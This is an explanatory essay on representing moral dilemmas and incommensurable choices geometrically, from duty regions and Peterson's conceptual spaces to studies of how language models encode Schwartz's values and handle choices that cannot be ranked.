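The simplest way to combine reasons is to add their vectors. If the student's reasons to join are positive numbers on a line and the reasons to stay are negative, a reason of 1 to join and a reason of −1 to stay add up to 0. Reasons of 10 and −10 also add up to 0, and the total is also 0 for someone with no reason to do either. Extra dimensions make no difference if the two vectors are exactly opposite.

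This loses a distinction that matters in ethics. A moral theory can fail to guide someone by recommending two incompatible acts or by recommending nothing at all. Thomas Hill calls the second kind of failure a "gap". Adding the reasons turns both failures into zero, whereas separate channels for the two sides keep them apart:

| Situation | Single total | Separate channels |
|---|---|---|
| A grave reason on each side | 0 | (10, 10) |
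| A slight reason on each side | 0 | (1, 1) |
| No reason on either side | 0 | (0, 0) |

Adding reasons can preserve the conflict between them if each has another coordinate for its strength, whatever its direction. The reason to join becomes (1, 1) and the reason to stay becomes (−1, 1). They add up to (0, 2), whereas having no reasons gives (0, 0). The coordinates of the total are the difference and the sum of the two channels, so they carry the same information as the channels. Scaling vectors to length one would lose some of that information, because (10, 10) and (1, 1) would both become about (0.71, 0.71).

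Each channel has to represent a particular duty rather than a value. If there is one channel for protecting one's children, both of Sophie's duties go into it and it has a reading of 2, the same as for a mother who has to bring two children in from the rain.

Unlike Sophie, that mother can do both things. Even separate channels would not show this difference, because their values would be (1, 1) for both women. To represent a dilemma, a space must also show which acts are available.

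### Duties as regions of acts

Regions of a space can represent a genuine moral dilemma. In another illustration, each point is a way for the student to spend the coming year. The first coordinate is the share of the year he spends with the Free French, and the second is the share he spends with his mother. The available points form a triangle because neither share can be negative and together they cannot exceed 1. He meets his duty to France if the first share is at least 0.6, and his duty to his mother if the second is at least 0.6.

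He can fight all year, at (1, 0), or stay all year, at (0, 1), so each duty's region contains an available act. But an act in both regions would need shares of the year that add up to at least 1.2, so no available act meets both duties.

The two regions overlap outside the triangle, for instance at (0.7, 0.7). This corresponds to Marcus's idea that conflicting duties can be consistent, since the agent could meet both if he could be in two places at once. It also fits Williams's view that the conflict comes from circumstances, since different circumstances would change the triangle but not the duties.

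The same method works for Sophie. Let the first coordinate be 1 if her son lives and the second be 1 if her daughter lives. The guard allows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), but not (1, 1). Her duty to her son is the region where the first coordinate is 1, and her duty to her daughter is the region where the second is 1. Each region contains one available point, but no available point lies in both. This works even though both coordinates measure the same value. The shopper's tins can have the same three points, but that map has no duty regions.

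The either-or duty has its own map, which joins the two regions into one. At (1, 0) on this map, Sophie has met her only duty, whereas with separate regions she has met one duty and failed another. But a method limited to convex regions, like the one that failed in the example of conflicting loyalties, can't represent the student's either-or duty. A convex region containing (1, 0) and (0, 1) must also contain (0.5, 0.5), and half a year in each place meets neither duty. Averaging the two options gives the same useless compromise.

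The regions alone don't determine which inferences are valid. Agglomeration would give the student a further duty to act within the overlap of his two regions, and since no available act lies there, "ought implies can" would then produce a contradiction. In the other derivation, he would have a duty to stay outside the region for France because every available way of meeting his duty to his mother lies outside it. Whoever builds the system has to decide whether to allow these steps.

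The geometry also doesn't show whether one duty overrides the other. In the case of Plato's borrower, one region represents returning the weapon and another represents protecting people. As in the student's case, no available act falls in both. The map needs a separate label to show that one duty overrides the other. Even with such labels, a missing one could mean that neither duty overrides the other or that nobody knows which one does.

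### Why residue needs more than a map

If the student fights all year, his act is 0.6 away from the region for his duty to his mother. That distance doesn't reliably measure the residue. Bill met all his duties and still feels guilt, while Plato's borrower fell short of one and may owe his friend little more than an explanation. The distance also doesn't show what would make amends. The philosopher Lisa Tessman argues that nothing could make amends for failing in some duties, because no benefit can counterbalance the failure.

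Moral residue also depends on the past. Suppose two men live with their mothers after the war, and one had left his mother to fight while the other had stayed. They may now have the same options and the same ordinary duties, but the one who left may have something to make up to his mother. A map of their present choices would be the same for both men, so it would not show this difference.

History can affect whether a conflict counts as a dilemma. Alan Donagan accepted that people can create dilemmas through their own wrongdoing, for example by making two promises they know they cannot both keep, but he did not accept that the world can impose dilemmas on innocent people. The region map would be the same whether or not the person's wrongdoing caused the conflict.

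An embedding could store moral residue by using extra coordinates to record duties left unmet in earlier situations. Somebody would first have to judge what the person still owes and to whom, because the positions of the acts and regions don't determine either.

### Peterson's geometry of moral principles

The philosopher Martin Peterson presented a geometric method for applied ethics in a 2017 book on the ethics of technology. In his space, each point represents a case, meaning a whole situation of moral choice, not a single act. The closer two points are, the more morally similar the cases are.

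The method draws on Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, which treats concepts as regions around typical examples. A child classes a penguin as a bird because it seems more like a crow than like a typical fish. Peterson applies the same idea to five principles. As Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, state them, a technological intervention is morally right only if:

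- **Cost-benefit:** its surplus of benefits over costs is greater than that of every alternative.
- **Precaution:** people take reasonable measures against threats that are uncertain but not negligible.
- **Sustainability:** it causes no significant long-term depletion of natural, social or economic resources.
- **Autonomy:** it does not reduce the independence, self-governance or freedom of the people it affects.
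- **Fairness:** it does not lead to unfair inequalities among them.

Each principle has a paradigm case, such as internet censorship in China for autonomy. Shea (2019), in a review of *The Ethics of Technology*, describes two ways to find one. Sometimes there is a direct reason to regard a case as the most typical. Otherwise, the paradigm is the average position of several cases to which the principle clearly applies. The space then divides into Voronoi regions, each containing the points closer to one paradigm case than to any other. Ideally, the principle for a region decides every case in it, and the other principles have no weight.

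Different values can therefore decide two nearly identical cases on opposite sides of the boundary. If the paradigm for autonomy is at 0 on a line and the one for fairness is at 4, autonomy alone decides a case at 1.9 and fairness alone decides a case at 2.1.

Peterson softens this by allowing a principle to have several paradigm cases. Suppose autonomy has paradigms at 0 and 2, and fairness has paradigms at 4 and 6. Pairing each autonomy paradigm with each fairness paradigm gives four halfway boundaries, at 2, 3, 3 and 4. A case at 2.5 is on the autonomy side of three boundaries and on the fairness side of one. Verheyen and Peterson suggest using such proportions as a rough measure of how far each principle applies, which here gives 75% for autonomy and 25% for fairness. Peterson holds that acts in such overlapping regions can be both right and wrong to some degree.

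### A test with 475 students

Verheyen and Peterson tested the idea on 475 engineering students at Texas A&M University. Each student read ten cases, two for each principle, and rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs on a seven-point scale. The researchers told them to ignore accidental similarities, such as those in history or physical setting. The students also chose which of the five principles should apply to each case, or "none". They did this before rating the similarities in Survey A and afterward in Survey B. After removing students who failed attention checks, misunderstood the instructions or admitted making too little effort, the researchers kept 173 responses to Survey A and 219 to Survey B.

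For every case, the principle that the researchers had intended was the most popular choice, though by very different margins. Four of the ten cases show the range:

| Case | Intended principle | Chose it (A, B) | Next most popular (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger space shuttle disaster | Precaution | 86%, 82% | None: 6%, 11% |
| Internet censorship in China | Autonomy | 83%, 81% | Fairness: 10%, 11% |
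| SpaceX launchpad near a village | Fairness | 62%, 59% | Autonomy: 17%, 23% |
| Cost of carbon dioxide emissions | Cost-benefit | 46%, 55% | Sustainability: 33%, 27% |

The researchers then used multidimensional scaling, which places cases so that the distances between them match the average similarity ratings as closely as possible. In three dimensions, the two cases for each principle ended up close together in both surveys. In two dimensions, autonomy and fairness were hard to separate. Stress, the usual measure of error, was 0.088 in three dimensions for each survey, narrowly below the 0.092 cut-off for a result clearly better than chance. Random data averaged 0.140.

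Most of the structure came from similarity between cases about the same principle. When the researchers kept only one case per principle, the large majority of the 32 possible combinations failed a test for any structure in the ratings. The survey is therefore good evidence that people see two cases about autonomy as alike, but weak evidence about how far autonomy is from, say, sustainability.

### Similar in what respect?

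Shrader-Frechette, in *The Ethics of Technology*, another review of the book, had objected that it makes no sense to ask how morally similar two cases are without adding "with respect to what?" If one person is thinking of catastrophic consequences and another of fairness, averaging their answers mixes different concepts. Lokhorst (2018), in *Martin Peterson*, raised the same problem and also asked why there should be exactly five principles, when four or six would divide the space just as neatly, and why these five.

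Verheyen and Peterson answer that the averaged ratings were highly reliable, at 0.99 in both surveys. But individual students agreed much less, with an average correlation of 0.29 in Survey A and 0.23 in Survey B, and only 9% of them matched all ten cases to the intended principles. Under the standard reliability formula, averaging over 173 people turns a correlation of 0.29 into a reliability of about 0.99. This high reliability shows that another large group of similar students would produce much the same average, not that each student has the same moral space.

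A further analysis stretched or shrank the shared dimensions for each student and found nobody whose ratings were unrelated to the group's space. Students in Survey B also produced the same clusters before seeing the principles. These results count against the suspicion that the ratings are a jumble of unrelated concepts. Lokhorst's question is harder to answer with this survey, because the researchers chose the cases to fit the five principles. Verheyen and Peterson accept that one might prefer four principles or add new ones.

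The choice of cases matters even more for dilemmas. Shrader-Frechette complained that the short case descriptions in Peterson's earlier studies left out most of the morally relevant facts. For example, a case about greenhouse gases mentioned only rising emissions, so most people unsurprisingly chose sustainability. The 2020 survey again used short descriptions, each meant to represent one principle, and students could choose only one principle per case. In the emissions case, 46% chose cost-benefit and 33% chose sustainability, but the survey can't show whether students disagreed about which principle applied or whether many of them felt drawn to both.

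### Do degrees of rightness preserve a dilemma?

Peterson's treatment of clashing principles preserves part of what defenders of dilemmas care about. According to Shrader-Frechette, he holds that when principles clash, every option is somewhat wrong, so no choice leaves the person entirely in the right. The either-or account of Sophie's duty doesn't imply this. Shrader-Frechette thinks Peterson's view goes too far. The fossil-fuel industry's appeal to costs clashes with scientists' appeal to fairness and sustainability, but she argues that this doesn't show that halting climate change is somewhat wrong.

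But being somewhat wrong is different from failing a duty that applies in full. The proportions in Verheyen and Peterson's measure show how uncertain the boundary between two principles is, not how strongly each binds. They always add up to 100%, so two principles that apply equally get 50% each if no others apply. In a dilemma, both duties apply in full, so the separate channels are (1, 1) rather than (0.5, 0.5).

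Two principles can also overlap without conflicting. In the launchpad case, SpaceX plans to launch rockets near a village without compensating the residents, who will face evacuations and possible damage to their homes. Most students chose fairness and some chose autonomy, but both principles could well condemn the plan. Whether principles conflict depends on what they require of particular acts, and a space of whole cases doesn't contain that information.

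Verheyen and Peterson acknowledge a related limit. Ross thought that people must balance their duties against one another before they know what to do, but the similarity ratings describe the situation only after that balancing. Shea found that in practice the need to weigh principles returned in other forms, such as disputes about which paradigm case was closest.

In *Ethics in the Gray Area*, Peterson develops the idea that rightness comes in degrees and considers whether a person should choose at random among options that are somewhat right. He proposes that the chance of choosing an act should reflect how right it is. A coin toss would give Sophie's children equal chances and may be the fairest way to decide. But if she really has a duty to each child, she will still completely fail one of them.

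Sophie's case also shows a gap in the method. Degrees of rightness arise where different principles overlap, but both of her duties come from the same principle. However many paradigm cases that principle has, her situation can lie deep inside its region, and the map would then show no conflict.

A dilemma could still appear when someone applies a principle. The autonomy principle permits an intervention only if it does not reduce anyone's freedom, so if every option reduces somebody's freedom, none is right. The cost-benefit principle, as worded in the survey, requires a surplus greater than that of every alternative, so if two options tie for the largest surplus, neither is right. Changing "greater than" to "at least as large as" would remove this supposed dilemma without changing the position of any point in the space.

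## How do trained language models arrange values internally?

In the maps of the student's choice and Sophie's choice, a person decided what each coordinate meant. Nobody does this for a large language model, so researchers have to look for values in the vectors it learns from text. Many compare what they find with a circle of values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992.

### Schwartz's circle

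In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines ten values by their goals. The goal of power, for example, is status and control over people, and the goal of benevolence is the welfare of people one often meets. He arranges the values in a circle that runs from self-direction through stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, then back to self-direction. Most of the values fall into one of four groups, but hedonism belongs partly to two of them, openness and self-enhancement.

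| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Self-enhancement |

Schwartz calls neighbouring values in his circle compatible because pursuing one tends to help with the other. Someone who seeks personal success will often gain social position too, so achievement sits beside power. Values on opposite sides conflict because pursuing one tends to hinder the other, as seeking success for oneself can get in the way of helping others.

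The evidence for the circle comes from surveys of how much people care about each value. Researchers measure how the values correlate across people, then use multidimensional scaling to draw a map. Values with a strong positive correlation end up close together, and negatively correlated ones end up far apart (*An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*). According to *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Schwartz and Bilsky first found the circle this way, using an older survey of 36 values. Schwartz reports evidence for it in samples from 67 nations. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) presents a later version with 19 values, and scaling "largely" supported their predicted order.

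"Conflict" on this map is a pattern in people's priorities. Suppose Anna rates tradition 6 out of 6 and stimulation 5, while Ben rates tradition 5 and stimulation 6. They rank the two values in opposite orders, but both care a great deal about both values and may never have had to choose between them.

*Value-related educational goals of primary school teachers* also found the circle in individual priorities, using answers from 1,523 Swiss and 1,149 British people. Its method, unfolding, places people and values on one map so that each person is nearest the values they care about most. But because unfolding ranks values by their distance from a person's point, it cannot leave two of them unranked. Schwartz makes a similar assumption in his theory, where one defining feature of values is that each person orders them by importance.

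These rankings are also very general. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) point out in *Value Faces* that the standard questionnaire gives one profile per person, so it cannot show how priorities differ between relationships. They used a language model to rate the values that 18 people expressed in 79 chat logs. Using only these ratings, a classifier could match a conversation to the right relationship at twice the odds of chance.

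### An earlier map that needed human labels

Before researchers looked for Schwartz's circle inside language models, others asked whether sentence embeddings distinguish kinds of moral concern at all. Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into five pairs of virtue and vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. They worked with about 35,000 tweets that people had labelled with these ten categories.

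Park and colleagues compared a ready-made embedding with two further-trained versions, one that used human labels and one that did not. They grouped the words of a moral dictionary by their positions in each space. The ready-made embedding separated most cleanly into two groups, which fits earlier evidence that such embeddings contain a single direction from "do" to "don't". The embedding trained with labels separated best into nine groups, close to the theory's ten. When the researchers divided the words into ten groups, 71% of words in the labelled version belonged to their group's most common category, compared with 56% in the ready-made one and 45% in the one trained without labels. They concluded that a pluralist map of morality requires human labels.

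Even in the labelled version, closeness was hard to interpret. Tweets about fairness had an average cosine of 0.35 with tweets about cheating but only 0.13 with tweets about harm, although half of the training examples pushed virtues away from their own vices. Care and purity were close, at 0.50, partly because tweets about Hurricane Sandy in both categories mentioned God. Two moral categories can therefore be close because they mean similar things, because they are opposites on the same subject, or because people discussed them in connection with the same event.

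More recent work relies less on human labellers. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) trained a value embedding with labels from a panel of seven language models and asked people to label only the cases the panel could not decide.

### How to find a value direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a vector for every word or part of a word. These vectors are the model's activations. To find a direction for benevolence, researchers collect responses that express benevolence and responses that don't, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

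benevolence direction = average when expressed − average when not expressed.

Steering means adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activations while it writes, which usually makes the model express the value more. Researchers compare the directions for two values using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

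This method also needs labelled examples, but only to locate the direction. The labels do not change the model, so any structure among the directions either was already in the model or comes from the choice of examples.

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 26,334 questions that people had put to chatbots. They collected answers both with no special instructions and with an instruction to prioritise a particular value, and another language model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. This gave each value two directions, one for each condition. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, steering along these directions raised scores on Schwartz's questionnaire by an average of 1.7 and 2.2 points respectively on a six-point scale, so the directions affect what the model says about values.

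For each value, Han and colleagues next computed the axis that its two directions share. The plane that best captures how the ten shared axes differ accounted for 72.5% of the variance. Ten vectors can vary around their average in nine independent ways, so if the variance were spread evenly, two dimensions would account for only about 22%.

On this plane, the values clustered in Schwartz's four groups. When Han and colleagues rotated and scaled the values' positions to match the theoretical circle, the four groups fitted fairly well, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7 (1 would be a perfect fit). The fit for the ten separate values was better than chance. They found no circle when they applied the same analysis to the axes on which the two conditions differ, which suggests that the circle reflects the values rather than the model's response to instructions. However, more than a quarter of the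 variance lies outside the plane, so two values that look close on it may be further apart in the model.

*Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar partial match in a model trained to check whether behaviour fits a person's values. The order of the model's value vectors scored 0.75 for agreement with the circle, where 1 is a perfect match.

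### How closely do the directions follow the circle?

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested a 20-value version of the circle. They built about 26,000 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer that is neutral about it, so the examples don't themselves set one value against another.

If the 20 values were evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours would be 18 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.95. The cosine would be 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for values ten steps apart. Abootorabi and colleagues compared these ideal cosines with the measured ones for all 190 pairs of values, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both sets put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.5-9B before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a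 text predictor into an assistant.

| How the direction was found | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages, after splitting activations into simpler features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Plain difference in averages | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Unprocessed activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Adjusting a vector until the model picks the desired answer | 0.11 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.51 is a real but loose resemblance, with the circle accounting for about a quarter of the variation in the cosines. The reported probability of getting this by chance is below one in ten trillion, but the evidence is weaker than this probability implies, because the calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent when they come from only 20 vectors.

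The vectors in the last row of the table were found by adjusting them until the model gave the right answers. They steered the model about as well as the others, but their arrangement had almost no relation to the circle. A vector can therefore control how a model talks about a value without standing in the expected relation to other values, and the geometry that researchers read off a model depends partly on how they find the vectors.

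In the two model families where Abootorabi and colleagues compared sizes, larger models matched the circle better. Across families, a model's general ability did not reliably predict its match. Gemma-4-31B, one of the strongest open models, scored 0.38 with the plain method, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.41.

Part of the resemblance may come from the examples. If many texts express both benevolence and universalism, the two directions will be similar because they share data. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a set that favoured texts with a single label. The correlations fell, but the gap between the methods remained.

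### What a negative cosine means here

Before computing the cosines, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one. This removes whatever the directions have in common, such as a general tendency to talk about values. After the subtraction, two values count as opposite if they differ from the average in opposite ways, even if their original directions were nearly the same. Suppose the direction for tradition is (10, 1), the direction for stimulation is (10, −1), and the average is (10, 0). The cosine of the two original directions is 0.98. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

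This step also makes some negative cosines inevitable. If the adjusted directions for 20 values have equal lengths, the cosines between different values must average about −0.05, whatever the values are.

The same caution applies to a test of how steering towards one value affects others. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value and measured how often the model chose answers expressing each of the other 19. Steering along directions that matched the circle well tended to promote neighbouring values and suppress opposing ones. But the researchers first subtracted averages from the results, so a "suppressed" value may have gained less than expected rather than declined. Each question also paired an answer expressing one value with a neutral answer, so the model never had to choose between two values.

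Kim and colleagues came closer to a real conflict by prompting language models to express two values at set strengths. The effects of similar values roughly added up, but with opposed values the models favoured one at the expense of the other. When the prompt called for strong rejection of both values in an opposed pair, such as conformity and hedonism, expression of one often fell sharply while the other fell less or even rose slightly. A person can easily reject both, as an austere rebel does, so the models treated the two values as more tightly opposed than they need to be.

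### Using the circle to correct a classifier

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, imposed the circle on a classifier from outside. They trained the classifier to label sentences with the 19 values of the refined theory, then added a step that adjusts its labels by giving a small bonus to pairs close together on the circle and a penalty to pairs nearly opposite. As controls, they ran the same step with the values in a random order around the circle and with distances based on how often labels occurred together in the training data.

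| Order used to adjust the labels | Mismatch with Schwartz's circle (lower is better) | Accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 0.293 |
| Random circle | 0.563 | 0.294 |
| Labels that occur together | 0.563 | 0.294 |
| Schwartz's circle | 0.548 | 0.294 |

Only Schwartz's order reduced the mismatch more than slightly. Yeste and Rosso regard this as the main evidence that the true order matters. But the measure of mismatch is based on Schwartz's order, which gave the step using that order an advantage. Accuracy gives no order such an advantage, but it stayed the same because the researchers required it to. When they built the circle into the classifier's training instead, a random circle reduced the errors as much as the real one. The experiment shows that software can make labels more consistent with the theory, but not that the theory describes the sentences better.

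The penalty can make real moral conflict harder to detect. A sentence about someone torn between ambition and helping a friend expresses two opposing values. If the classifier normally needs to be 50% confident to apply a label, the penalty raises the threshold for the second value to about 55%. Yeste and Rosso kept the penalty small for this reason, and they acknowledge that a badly specified circle could hide real conflicts. In practice, the step changed the labels of only about 2.5% of sentences.

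### When moral value leaks into grammar and price

A model may also fail to separate different kinds of value. In *Value as Semantic Embedding*, Leshinskaya and Chakroff found that embeddings from GPT-3.5 mixed up moral value with pleasure and self-interest. "Winning the lottery" received a high moral value, and "losing my wallet" a low one.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested this more carefully with moral, grammatical and economic value. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine. For each sentence, they made four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors and four that mentioned a background object, such as a watch, at different prices. Morality therefore varied independently of grammar and of price. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

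Many models did not keep moral judgments out of their ratings of grammar and price. Qwen2.5-7B gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, though the sentence has no errors. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages. The table shows how strongly four models' grammar and price ratings tracked what they were supposed to measure and how strongly they tracked people's moral ratings.

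| Model | Grammar: correct / moral | Price: correct / moral |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 / 0.45 | 0.30 / 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 / 0.37 | 0.29 / 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 / 0.40 | 0.81 / 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 / 0.09 | 0.61 / 0.46 |

Morality influenced the models' ratings of grammar and price, but grammar and price had little effect on their moral ratings, which followed people's closely. Larger models were not reliably better, and both base and instruction-tuned versions had the problem. Cho and colleagues suspect that it begins with the word "good", which people use for deeds, sentences and objects alike, and that later training on rewards reinforces it.

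Cho and colleagues tested whether moral information was causing the errors. They found a moral direction from 48 good and 48 bad actions and interfered with it while the models rated grammar and price. Ordinary ablation, which deletes the part of each activation that lies along the direction, gave unreliable results, so they reversed that part instead. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between price ratings and true prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and grammar ratings improved too. Ratings unrelated to value, such as animal sizes, did not change.

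So moral information does interfere with the other judgments. But reversing it is a stronger change than removing it, and some of the improvement may come from one error cancelling another. Reversing it also made the model's moral ratings less accurate, lowering their correlation with people's ratings from 0.92 to 0.68 in the middle layers. Cho and colleagues do not recommend reversal as a repair.

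Leaks like this can hide a conflict from any method that compares options on separate scores. Suppose joining scores 3 for France and 1 for his mother, while staying scores 1 for France and 3 for his mother. If every unit for France also adds 1.2 to the score for his mother, that second score becomes 4.6 for joining and 4.2 for staying. Joining is then ahead on both scores, and the conflict disappears. A leak this large is plausible, since Qwen2.5-7B's price ratings depended more on morality than on price.

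### Opposite values and incommensurable options

Even a perfect circle in a model's activations would not show that it represents incommensurability. Suppose the directions for stimulation and tradition were exact opposites, so that an option scoring t for stimulation always scores −t for tradition. Every gain for one would then be an equal loss for the other. No option could dominate another, so A+ could never be better than A. Combining the scores doesn't help. With a weight of w on stimulation and 1 − w on tradition, the total is

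(2w − 1) × t,

which ranks all options along a single line, or ties them all if w is one half. If the permitted weights lie on both sides of one half, no option is better than any other. The small improvement pattern cannot arise in any of these cases. Exact opposites trade off one for one along a single axis, and that is a common scale.

Any other angle allows the pattern. As long as two directions are neither identical nor exactly opposite, options can have any combination of scores on them, including the (3, 1), (3.1, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 3.1) of the student's four options. This holds whether the directions are 18 or 162 degrees apart. We therefore cannot tell from the cosine between two value directions whether any options involving those values are incommensurable.

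Distance around the circle is also a poor guide to how hard a choice is. The student is torn between personal devotion and a wider morality. These correspond most closely to benevolence, which concerns people one often meets, and universalism, which concerns everyone, and the two values are neighbours on the circle. Sophie owes the same care to both of her children, so her conflict lies at a single point. If distance measured difficulty, the student would have one of the easier choices and Sophie would have no conflict. Choices between opposite values can also be easy, as when someone who cares about both tradition and stimulation goes skydiving on Saturday and to church on Sunday.

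Han and colleagues tested their directions on written dilemmas in which two values clash. Steering made the model's answers favour the chosen value, but it could have the same effect on a model with a single exact ranking of all options.

### An experiment on small improvements

None of these experiments compared an option with a slightly better version of itself, as the small improvement test requires. Researchers could do this with the same tools. They would first write several hundred sets of four options, such as a legal career and a clarinet career, each with and without ten dollars more in salary, and check that most people think the ten dollars does not settle the choice. They would need three kinds of control:

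- **Ties**, such as the same legal job at two firms, where ten dollars should settle the matter.
- **Easy choices between very different options**, such as a happy clarinet career and a miserable legal one, so that a difference in subject isn't mistaken for a hard choice.
- **Missing information**, such as two sealed envelopes of money, where the question is which holds more.

The researchers would show a model each pair in both orders and record its activations just before it answers. A model's ranking of the options also depends on how its developers trained it to talk, so the activations might differ from the answer. The researchers would use only the easy choices to find the direction that separates "the first option is better" from "the second option is better", then measure where the ties and the hard choices fall along it.

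| Pair | No improvement | First option gets $10 more | Second option gets $10 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same job at two firms | Level | First ahead | Second ahead |
| Two careers, if the model treats them as equal | Level | First ahead | Second ahead |
| Two careers, if the model treats them as incommensurable | Neither ahead | Neither ahead | Neither ahead |

The model must also rank each improved career clearly above its original, or the last row could mean that the ten dollars had no effect. Noise could hide a small lead in any one pair, so it is better to compare averages across pairs. If the readings reflect a single score, adding ten dollars to one of two evenly ranked careers should shift the comparison about as much as adding it to one of two identical jobs. A much smaller shift would be evidence against a single score. As the improvement grows from ten dollars to a hundred thousand,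 the improved career should eventually move ahead, and careers with less in common should require a larger improvement.

Missing information could produce the same readings, so the researchers would then add details. Stating the sums in the envelopes should change the reading immediately, while describing the two careers more fully should often leave it unchanged. The researchers could also use examples about careers and holidays to look for a direction that separates hard choices from ties, then test it on gifts and medical treatments. Reversing that direction, as Cho and colleagues did with morality, should change how the model handles hard choices but not how it judges animal sizes.

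Running these tests before and after instruction tuning would show whether the tuning weakens the pattern, as it weakened the circle. A clear pattern would mean that the model had learned how people treat hard choices. Dorr and colleagues think people find incommensurability plausible because "better" is vague, and that result would be consistent with their view.

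## Can AI systems recognise options that cannot be ranked, and what should they do then?

Researchers can test a model's answers to hard comparisons without looking at its activations. The simplest tests use invented preferences, so the researchers know exactly which comparisons follow from them.

### Questions with no answer

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave such preferences to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model, OSS-120B. Some questions could be answered from the preferences. Others could not, and the right response was to say so. The models did much worse on the unanswerable questions, with accuracy close to zero in several settings.

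In one test, the models compared bundles of items. Suppose someone ranks four items a, b, c and d, from best to worst. Her ranking doesn't settle whether she would prefer the bundle of a and d or the bundle of b and c, because a is better than both b and c, but d is worse than both. On almost every pair like this, all four models favoured the bundle with the best single item, even when it held one item and the other held twenty. Their answers rarely identified this as an assumption.

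In another test, the models read a list of comparisons, such as "a over b" and "b over c", and had to work out whether a chain of comparisons ranked one item above another. Claude and Gemini often ranked pairs that no chain linked, for example by counting how many comparisons each item won. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B stopped searching too early and called linked items incomparable, so their good scores on the unrankable pairs came partly from poor searching. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as a multiple-choice option helped Gemini, but Claude then chose it even when there was enough information.

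These questions test for missing information rather than incommensurability. The person may well prefer one bundle and not have said so. But someone who found the bundles incommensurable would leave the same gap in her stated preferences, and a model that assumed a preference without saying so would give her a ranking she doesn't have. All four models date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

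### Characters who are torn

In *CLASH*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 345 high-stakes dilemmas. In one, someone must either debit a customer's account without consent or let a woman lose her job. Each dilemma came with descriptions of a character's values, and the model had to judge whether the character would find the action acceptable. If the character gave equal weight to both sides, the right answer was "ambiguous". If the character saw both sides but put one first, the right answer was "yes" or "no". Random guessing would score 33%.

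| Model | Correct when the character is torn | Correct when the character puts one side first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 12% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 95% |
| Mistral 123B | 63% | 85% |

Models that reason at length before answering mostly did worse on the torn characters than ordinary models from the same family, though Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception.

A character who gives both sides equal weight might think the two options are equally good. A model that gives each option a single score could therefore output "ambiguous" whenever the scores tie, and pass the test without representing incommensurability.

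Newer models seem to give firmer answers. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that older models such as Llama-2-7B-Chat often gave middling probabilities to breaking a moral rule, while newer and larger ones, including GPT-5.1, mostly gave probabilities near zero or one. This is probably because training on human preferences penalises non-committal answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found near-perfect completeness for most models when they chose between investment portfolios. But models with high completeness did not always treat two identical portfolios alike, and all but one of the open models tended to favour whichever option came first. A firm answer is therefore weak evidence that a model ranks the options.

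### The Identification Problem

Kangyu Wang argues that current AI agents cannot tell incommensurable options from equal ones, and calls this the Identification Problem. He considers several apparent signs that a system has recognised a hard choice.

One is entropy, which measures how evenly a system spreads its probabilities. A 50/50 split between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90/10 split has about 0.47 bits. High entropy, like a reward model's prediction of 50%, is not a clear sign that options cannot be ranked, since either can also come from a tie or a lack of data.

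Another sign is how a language model describes a choice. Asked to choose between a cheaper holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona with Gaudí's architecture, a model may well call the choice hard and explain why. Wang replies that the model is playing the role of a decision-maker and has no stake of its own in the food or the cost. That matters less if the model is only an adviser, since a doctor can describe a patient's hard choice without facing it. A more practical worry is that a model's hedging may not affect its answer. In the case of Carole's job, Qwen3-32B's reasoning went back and forth with "maybe" but ended in "no", when the right answer was "ambiguous".

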